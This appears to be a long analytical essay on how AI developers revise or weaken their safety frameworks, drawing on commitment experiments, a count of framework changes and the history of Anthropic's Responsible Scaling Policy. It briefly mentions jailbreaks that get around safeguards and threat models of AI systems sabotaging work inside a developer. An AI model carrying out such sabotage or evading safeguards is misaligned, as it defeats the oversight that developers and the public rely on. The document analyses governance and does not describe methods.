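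Levendusky and Horowitz introduced this treatment in 2012. According to Levy and colleagues, approval in that earlier experiment was 33 percent for a president who never got involved and 39 percent for one who made a threat, then backed down citing new information. The six-point difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that a good reason can cancel the penalty for backing down is stronger than the evidence that it reliably raises approval.

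A developer that discovers it set its threshold badly can therefore amend its safety promise and say why without being ruined. But an audience that forgives well-founded changes will also forgive unfounded ones if it can't tell them apart. In the earlier numerical example, once the trigger fired, the worried party would lose a net 20 by complying and 30 by reneging. An excuse that cut the loss from reneging by more than a third would lead it to renege.

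These surveys presented the new information as fact, so respondents did not have to judge whether it was real. If 65 percent of people who believed the president approved, and 29 percent of those who did not, about 61 percent of the public would have to believe the excuse for backing down to get as much approval as staying out from the start. The required share could be higher, since people may resent a false excuse more than no excuse.

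The excuse can reduce the penalty even without independent confirmation. In a smaller follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty on its own. The intelligence had a slightly larger effect. This is worrying for AI safety because the developer often runs the tests and announces the results itself.

An excuse may work without new evidence. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that a president could reduce the penalty for backing down by describing the retreat as in the national interest, even among the president's opponents. The nearest equivalent for a developer is the argument that stopping would give the lead to less careful rivals. The public may accept that argument as readily as new evidence about the model, so someone with more expertise has to check which of the two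 the developer is relying on.

### From presidents to AI companies

These surveys measured opinions of presidents and invasions, and nobody can convert 22 points of approval into lost sales, resignations or new regulation. Every respondent also learned of both the promise and the breach within a few minutes, so the surveys roughly measure the penalty when detection is certain. Few customers have read a safety framework, and fewer would notice if a developer reinterpreted one of its terms. The surveys also assigned promises to presidents at random, whereas developers choose whether to make them.

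An experiment on AI companies could use the same design. Every respondent would read that a company had released a powerful model without outside testing. The researchers would randomly vary whether the company had promised such testing and, if so, whether it ignored the promise, amended it a month before the release, or withdrew it because of competitors. Comparing these companies with one that had promised nothing would separate anger at the broken promise from dislike of the release. The researchers could ask about purchases and support for regulation as well as approval. They would also need to survey engineers, investors and officials, whose reactions probably matter more to a developer than the general public's.

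### Pledges when nobody knows where the danger begins

The surveys hold the temptation to renege fixed and measure the reaction, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) varies the incentive to keep a promise. The two economists put 400 students into groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. If the group contributed too little, everyone in it lost a large sum. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

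When the students knew the group needed 150 chips to avoid disaster, most groups reached the target. When they knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost certain. Students pledged less and contributed less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had no such effect.

Incentives explain the difference. If the danger point is known to be 150 and the others are about to contribute 135, a student who keeps a pledge of 15 saves the whole group, including themselves. If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student gives up the whole chip but shares the benefit with nine others, so they do better by breaking the pledge.

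AI developers are closer to the uncertain case, since nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. A safety framework can still use an exact test score as its trigger, which makes a breach easier to see and so may raise L. But a developer can't infer from the score that its own restraint will determine whether a catastrophe happens.

The game leaves out much of what might make a real developer keep its promises. The students were anonymous to one another and played no later rounds in which broken promises could cause others to distrust them, so their L was close to zero apart from conscience. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what pledges achieve without enforcement than about what companies with reputations would do.

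### What accepting a commitment reveals

A developer that agrees to a penalty for breaking its promise seems to understand that it will be tempted to break it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this inference in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019) on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Someone who foresees no trouble with self-control has no reason to take the conditional payment, because it can only leave them worse off. Yet 64 percent took it when the condition was at least 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16.

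Members randomly given the 12-visit condition went to the gym 3.5 more times on average. But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 if they stayed below the same visit thresholds, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. A desire to overcome laziness can't explain both choices. Most likely, many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and those most prone to such errors accepted both.

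Whether members took a contract was almost unrelated to how much they put off exercise or how well they foresaw doing so. On average, they gave future benefits 55 percent of the weight they gave present ones, but expected to give them 84 percent in the future. Some members saw a record of their past visits and learned that people at the gym tended to overestimate their attendance. Their expectations became more realistic, and they became less likely to commit to going more.

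Carrera and colleagues found the opposite of Breig and colleagues, whose students became more willing to pay for a binding choice after seeing their own record. The type of commitment may explain the difference. The students' commitment fixed their schedule in advance, whereas the gym contract left members free to stay home and lose $80. Members who realized they would probably stay home therefore had good reason to refuse the contract. A developer that understood its own temptation to renege might likewise refuse to post a deposit but agree to let an outside body control the release of its models.

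Unlike gym members, companies have lawyers and boards, and their temptation comes mostly from competition. The gym result is still a reason not to treat a signature as proof of foresight. Signatures may become more informative with experience. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which data-entry workers' demand for commitment was related to time inconsistency only after they had used the contracts repeatedly. A developer signing its first safety framework has no experience of what it will want to do when a trigger fires.

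## What counts of changes to developers' safety frameworks show

By July 2026, seven AI developers had rewritten their safety frameworks at least once, so anyone can compare the versions to see what became of the original promises. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, published the most thorough comparison in September 2026. It covers the twelve developers with a published framework and draws on 43 versions and any explanations the developers published for their changes. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had never issued a second numbered version, so the results describe only the other seven.

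### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and catalogued 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, even if the verb is only "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the corresponding passage in the newer one and recorded whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as additions.

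A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. A change that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own explanation, such as a changelog or blog post, without comparing the texts. A change is announced if the explanation makes clear which commitments changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the explanation names the commitment or its general topic but not the direction or substance, and silent if the explanation identifies neither. With A, P and S as the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes, the silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

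strict rate = (S + P)/(A + P + S)

lenient rate = S/(A + P + S)

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes when it moved from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026. Its changelog fully announced 14 of them, partly announced 10 and left out 3. That gives a strict rate of 13/27 (48 percent) and a lenient rate of 3/27 (11 percent), both the lowest in the study. But the changelog fully announced 8 of the 10 changes that strengthened a commitment and none of the 6 that weakened one. The other 11 changes were additions.

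### Old commitments weakened while frameworks grew

Across the twelve revisions, 230 changes weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment, and fewer than 80 strengthened one, so the first group made up 75 percent of the two groups combined. Eight revisions came with an explanation, but these explanations did not mention 64 percent of the 392 material changes in those revisions on the strict reading, or 30 percent on the lenient one. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

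| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
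| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI first to second draft (February 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI second draft to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

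Strengthenings outnumbered weakenings in three revisions: DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's small update of December 2025. The overall result doesn't depend on any one company. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings, but the share of weakenings is still 67 percent without it.

The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48 percent of all material changes. That assumption is too generous, since a new sentence about what a developer "may" do counts as an addition. Still, the frameworks grew longer even as developers loosened much of what earlier versions had promised. In the eight revisions with an explanation, developers added 151 commitments, removed 31 and moved eight elsewhere.

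Developers also disclosed strengthenings more clearly than weakenings. On the strict reading, they were silent about 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers left out the two kinds of change entirely at about the same rate, but they more often mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment without saying that it had become weaker. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

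The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but thin. Zhu's significance test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, even though changes in the same revision share a changelog. It is safer to compare whole revisions. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though in one of the seven the gap was only two points. If each revision were a coin flip, seven or more would come out this way about 3.5 percent of the time. Some of the comparisons also rest on very few cases. OpenAI, for example, strengthened only two commitments.

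Longer explanations did little to reduce the problem of unmentioned changes, but a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, solves most of it. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while two of them were not identified in the accompanying prose. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

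### How triggers and responses changed

Most of these changes have little to do with reneging. The most relevant are the 69 material changes to triggers and the 60 to what a test result requires. Several of the trigger changes removed a number. For example, version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework had a trigger for models that speed up AI research, which applied if a model "can or has been used" in a way that left AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and progress is compared with "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

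The "2x" was only an example, so its loss may matter less than the other two edits. The old trigger could fire before anyone had used the model to speed up research, while the new one fires only after the acceleration has happened. The old wording also fixed the baseline as the 2020–2024 rate. Suppose AI progress ran at a pace of 1 in those years, 1.6 in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026. Progress would have more than doubled from the baseline, so the old trigger would have fired. Under the new wording, someone could treat 2025 as the historical rate, find a rise of only 31 percent, and argue that the trigger had not fired.

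Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both companies lost points on several criteria. DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons had referred to "dual-use scientific protocols" and now refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". Its two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, became a single shared definition. DeepMind had also promised to update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, as it learned more, but now writes that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary".

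In the February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some situations. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. In June 2026 xAI also dropped its condition that it would release only models that were dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Zhu, the new version replaced this condition with risk criteria that contain no number.

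Stelling and colleagues listed only weakenings. Zhu's fuller count of the same two revisions found mostly weakenings too (34), but it also found 17 strengthenings. The two studies are not completely independent, because Zhu used some of Stelling and colleagues' examples to calibrate the coding.

Meta's first framework listed "Do not release" as the measure for a model that reached its high-risk threshold. The 2026 version changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta disclosed the change in the changelog. Meta may now release such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the old text, Meta also had to reduce the risk to that level, so the practical difference may be small. But the default is now to release with safeguards, which is an easier decision for a company under commercial pressure to defend.

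Meta had made an earlier change much less openly. By late March 2025, it had replaced its original framework with an altered version under the same version number. Among other edits, Meta deleted a few words from the description of the framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

DeepMind's version 3.0 also introduced a competitor clause, which lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with rivals' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry. If each new model is allowed to add 5 percent to the risk from existing models, ten releases in a row can raise the total by 63 percent, even if every developer follows its rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could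 put a careful developer at a disadvantage when its rivals are careless. Both points are reasonable, but once a framework contains such a clause, the level of risk it accepts can change without anyone editing the text, and a count of edits won't show that change.

A developer can also drop a possible trigger before defining it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's version 2.2 named destructive cyberattacks as a serious risk but left the threshold for later. Version 3.0 removed the category with the threshold still undecided, although Anthropic continued to test for the ability. Zhu found that when Anthropic explained version 3.0, it didn't mention dropping its promise to keep a list of such undecided cases. The removal left Anthropic with no cyber trigger, even for a model with strong hacking abilities, but it wasn't reneging,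 because no response was ever due.

### How reliable the count is

Zhu was the only person who did any of the coding, and language models did the rest. A version of Claude made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Three fresh runs of the model differed from the result on 249 rows, so Zhu re-examined those and had new instances of the model code them again without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. The models are products of Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

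These checks support the findings on the direction of change better than they support the silence rates. The two additional models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a developer had strengthened, weakened or otherwise altered a commitment (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on whether the developer had announced the change, scoring about 0.6, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination and subsequent review also cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent. The 30 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how strictly one reads a vague changelog.

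The counts give every commitment equal weight, so Microsoft's less frequent discussions and Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment each add one weakening to the total. Meta's 2026 revision has more strengthenings than weakenings, but one of the weakenings changed what Meta must do with a high-risk model. Someone who cares mainly about that commitment would not call the revision an improvement. Weighting the commitments by importance would help, but researchers would then have to agree on the weights.

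A change's absence from the changelog is also weak evidence that the developer meant to hide it. The staff who write changelogs usually know which themes they meant to change and may overlook dozens of smaller edits. That would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they leave out weakenings more often than other changes. Zhu suggests that organizations may describe what they add more fully than what they loosen, or that the people who write changelogs may be enthusiastic about the new measures.

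### A test for goalpost-moving

Zhu did not record how close each trigger was to firing, which is the greatest limitation for studying reneging. An edit made two years before any model comes near the trigger counts the same as one made a week before the test results arrive.

The published data could support a better test, because it includes the wording and category of every commitment and the date of every version. Researchers could sort the changes to triggers and responses (at most 129) by risk, such as biological weapons or automated AI research. Other researchers, who had not seen how the text changed, would then rate how close each trigger was to firing on the day of the revision. They would use only test results and forecasts from before that day, so that later events could not bias their ratings. The test would compare near and remote triggers within the same revision, because a developer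 that is loosening its whole framework will weaken both.

If developers are moving the goalposts, weakenings should make up a larger share of the changes to triggers their models are close to meeting than of the changes to remote triggers. The number of changes would be misleading, because developers learn most about a trigger as their models approach it and so have honest reasons to amend it then. But honest learning should sometimes show that a trigger was too lax. If nearly all the changes to near triggers favor the developer, while some changes to remote triggers strengthen them and others weaken them, learning is a poor explanation. It would remain possible, because the first frameworks may have been too strict in general, so researchers would still have to read the reasons the developers gave.

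The sample of 129 changes is small for this test. Even if the changes split evenly between near and remote triggers, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, and it is weaker still because changes cluster within revisions. Ratings of how close each trigger was would also be rough because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies often rely on private tests.

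In September 2025, DeepMind made the wording of its threshold for biological weapons less specific. It strengthened its safeguards against such weapons the same year, so the trigger was probably close to firing. But the timing alone doesn't show that DeepMind avoided its obligation, because it did add safeguards. Judging this case would require knowing whether the old wording called for more than DeepMind did.

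### The July 2026 review

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. In some cases the companies cited competitors' behavior. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an NPR item that Iowa Public Radio carried in July, reported that a third-party review, almost certainly this one, had found that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols".

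They use the phrase more loosely than a finding of goalpost-moving would require. The Index's summary shows that the pledges became weaker, but not that a red line was close when each company changed its text. The Index also draws partly on the same public documents that Zhu analyzed, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

The reviewers' outlook may have affected the grades they gave. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards. That objection concerns Mistral's failing grade.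 It does not affect whether the four leading companies loosened their pause pledges, which anyone can check by reading the pledges.

The panel also credited DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models in use inside the company, and Meta with describing its risks in more detail. On safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The panel's assessment matches Zhu's finding that developers were adding commitments while weakening old ones. By mid-2026 the leading frameworks covered more risks but were less likely to oblige a company to stop.

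### Weaker text and better practice

In reply to all of these comparisons, Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer may simplify its public document while improving its internal practices, and another may publish an impressive framework and ignore it. OpenAI is an example of the first. Its 2023 framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. Zhu found that the 2025 version left only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and that OpenAI's changelog didn't mention the change. Yet in July 2026 the institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers.

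So weaker wording is poor evidence that a company has stopped doing something, but it does let the company stop later without breaking a promise. The reply is also much less convincing for pause pledges than for testing. Outsiders can observe whether a developer works with external testers this year, but until a trigger fires, nobody can observe whether it would pause. Until then, the written promise is most of the evidence about what the developer will do, and weakening it removes information that good current practice can't replace.

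The text may also mislead in the opposite direction. A company other than the five developers with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria used by Stelling and colleagues. G42, an Emirati company, scored 38 percent on risk governance, while DeepMind scored 12 percent. This may mean that the leading developers could copy good practices from smaller rivals. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. If so, some of the strongest commitments come from the companies least likely to have to act on them soon.

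## Anthropic's scaling policy from its 2023 pause commitment to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. One of the policy's main triggers fired during that period, and the company carried out the required response. Nine months later it gave up its commitment to pause. Anthropic has kept the old versions online, so anyone can check what it had committed to at each date.

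### The promise of September 2023

The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level was a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, and more capable models needed a higher level. According to Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

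Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what protection models several generations away would need. It also suspected that one company might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the world would see the danger by the time models reached those levels, and governments would help coordinate the safeguards.

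At the higher levels, Anthropic had promised to stop unless it had safeguards that it had not yet specified and might not be able to build. The promise was demanding, but Anthropic would decide much of its content later.

### Looser tests and a heavier burden of proof

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it also listed on its policy page four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, though the change arguably required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had posed no more than minimal risk.

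Version 2.0 then relaxed two of the requirements that Anthropic had missed. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. Anthropic explained, convincingly, that the three-month cycle had pushed teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them. It also disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily. But when a developer misses a requirement and then removes it, outsiders can no longer hold the developer to it.

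The changelog reproduced in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two more important changes. The first concerned models that can survive and copy themselves without human help. This ability automatically triggered stricter safeguards under the 2023 policy, but only further evaluation and faster preparation under version 2.0. Anthropic said it had chosen the trigger partly as a stopgap and no longer thought the ability called for ASL-3 at the levels first considered.

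The second change made the policy stricter. Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A low score on an old list of questions was no longer enough for a model to pass, and doubt about a model now counted against releasing it under the existing safeguards.

Version 2.1 followed on 31 March 2025. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the threshold for AI research into two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

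The same version dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the level below. Anthropic argued that models do not gain dangerous abilities in neat groups, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a sensible way to run a testing programme, but it also meant that when Anthropic reached ASL-3 less than two months later, it was no longer committed to having defined the tests for ASL-4.

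### May 2025: a response carried out and a standard narrowed

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The trigger concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that this risk was low, which was enough to meet the trigger under the 2024 rule.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic's plan from October 2024 had four layers. Access controls would tailor safeguards to the type of user, and classifiers would filter conversations as they happened. Slower monitoring would look for what the classifiers missed, and a rapid-response team would patch newly discovered jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also published a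 report on how well the protections worked.

Anthropic later described the cost of all this to the company as reasonable. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer will carry out a promised response when it can afford to. It is also good evidence that expecting to have to do so can make a developer build the safeguards in time, an effect Anthropic says the policy had on its classifiers. The episode is much weaker evidence that a developer would keep a promise to pause, because a pause would cost far more.

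On 14 May, days before activating the safeguards, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which amended a footnote listing the attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Until then, the footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an insider had to be both highly skilled and under a state's influence to fall outside the standard. The new text excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so either description was enough.

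The new footnote excludes some people whom the old one did not. One hypothetical example is a senior engineer with no ties to any government who steals the weights out of a grudge. Another is an ordinary office worker whom a foreign intelligence service might blackmail into helping it.

Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind would involve many people using an unguarded model. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees were capable of stealing a model, so excluding them made little difference to the risk. For AI R&D-4, the main danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

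These arguments are about the threat, with no mention of a launch, and they would have been equally good a year earlier. The comparison with jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, though, because a company can patch a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights. If a single thief posts them online, everyone gets a model without safeguards. Theft is less likely than a jailbreak, but that alone isn't a reason to ignore it.

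The amendment may have changed little in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic had described non-binding plans for an insider-threat programme and for a rule requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights. The new footnote did not cancel those plans, but it removed the obligation to have security that would work against a capable insider.

How does May 2025 look under the four questions that separate keeping a promise, revising it and reneging on it?

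1. The evidence met the trigger as Anthropic had worded it since October 2024, because the company could no longer make an affirmative case that its models were far enough away. The 2023 wording relied on preset tests, so the answer under that text is less clear.
2. Anthropic introduced the protections against misuse and went on improving them. On security it had to meet only the amended standard, and its changelog does not address whether it could have met the old one.
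3. Firing was days away when the text changed.
4. Anthropic logged the change, published a redline and gave reasons that would have held with the trigger still remote.

So Anthropic kept the larger part of its promise. The footnote fits the definition of goalpost-moving because it weakened a requirement just before the requirement took effect. The reasons for the change are good enough that an honest correction is also plausible. If Anthropic already met the old standard, the edit made no practical difference; otherwise, it allowed Anthropic to avoid either missing its own requirement or delaying a model.

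### What replaced the pause commitment

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy in categorical terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by calling it a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that categorical commitment. In it, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

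| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for expert-backed teams in making novel weapons, far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; study the likeliest routes and brief policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
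| AI systems with the access and ability to commit high-stakes sabotage | Report on abilities, behavior, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields | Security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment checks, red-teaming and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that outsiders, insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

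Anthropic's plans are mostly lists of activities, whereas the recommendations call for results. Anthropic expects to achieve the recommended result for known weapons and for sabotage, though it offers no guarantee. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in safety practices but says it cannot guarantee how safe AI that advanced will be. The old promise to pause would have mattered most at these last two thresholds, but none of the company's listed plans includes a delay.

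Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with new publishing requirements. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is good enough. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it says the goals are not hard commitments.

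Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would think important. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A critical review may embarrass the company, but it doesn't stop a release. Compared with the old policy, version 3.0 gives outsiders much more information about the danger but much less assurance about how Anthropic will respond.

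### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The duty applies only to a highly capable model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic owes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
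| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their level of risk reduction |
| At least one competitor is close and cannot make that argument | No delay under the appendix |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in | Its best judgement |

A single close competitor with poor safeguards therefore releases Anthropic from both duties, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Under a third term, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

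Anthropic did not say how many months make a lead significant. Suppose it is four months ahead and needs six months to make its model safe. Even if four months counts as significant, the duty to delay ends once the lead has shrunk too far, and Anthropic may then release the model with the safety work unfinished. This follows from the clause's purpose, which is to avoid handing the lead to a less careful developer. The required delay can therefore never be much longer than the lead, however dangerous the model is.

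The standard of evidence also favors Anthropic. The October 2024 rule required more safeguards when the company was uncertain about a model. Under the appendix, it must stop only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it says it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

By 2025, a footnote in the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Safeguards remained the default until Version 3.0, which requires Anthropic to delay only if its rivals' position allows it.

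The policy keeps some of the conditions that METR had wanted for a competitor clause. If Anthropic believes that AI across the industry poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report. It must also get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. But it does not have to show that it first tried every other way of preventing the risk.

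### Thresholds rewritten after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and some of the changes tightened it. In April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also allowed the company to show the full text to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

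The threshold for automated research, which also defines the highly capable models subject to external review and the duties to delay, changed twice. The wording in version 3.0 was ambiguous, since a model that "could compress two years" of progress into one might double either individual researchers' output or the overall pace of AI progress. Doubling researchers' output is easier, because more research does not raise the overall pace proportionally.

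In version 3.1, Anthropic settled on the overall pace. It said on its policy page that the edit did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" that better reflected its original intent.

Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

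The second test does not count a speedup from AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose that AI once advanced at a pace of 1 without AI's help, and that a chip shortage would now cut the pace to 0.5, but AI systems doing research bring it back up to 1. They have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them, but the threshold is not met because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic addressed this case and argued that a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway improvement.

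That is reasonable if the shortage lasts. If it ends, the same AI researchers could push the pace to 2 at once, and Anthropic might have had little time to prepare. A threshold that depends on chip supply also no longer measures only what the models can do, although the staff-replacement test partly makes up for this. The new wording is better than Google DeepMind's "historical rates" in one respect, because years in which AI was already speeding up research can't raise Anthropic's baseline.

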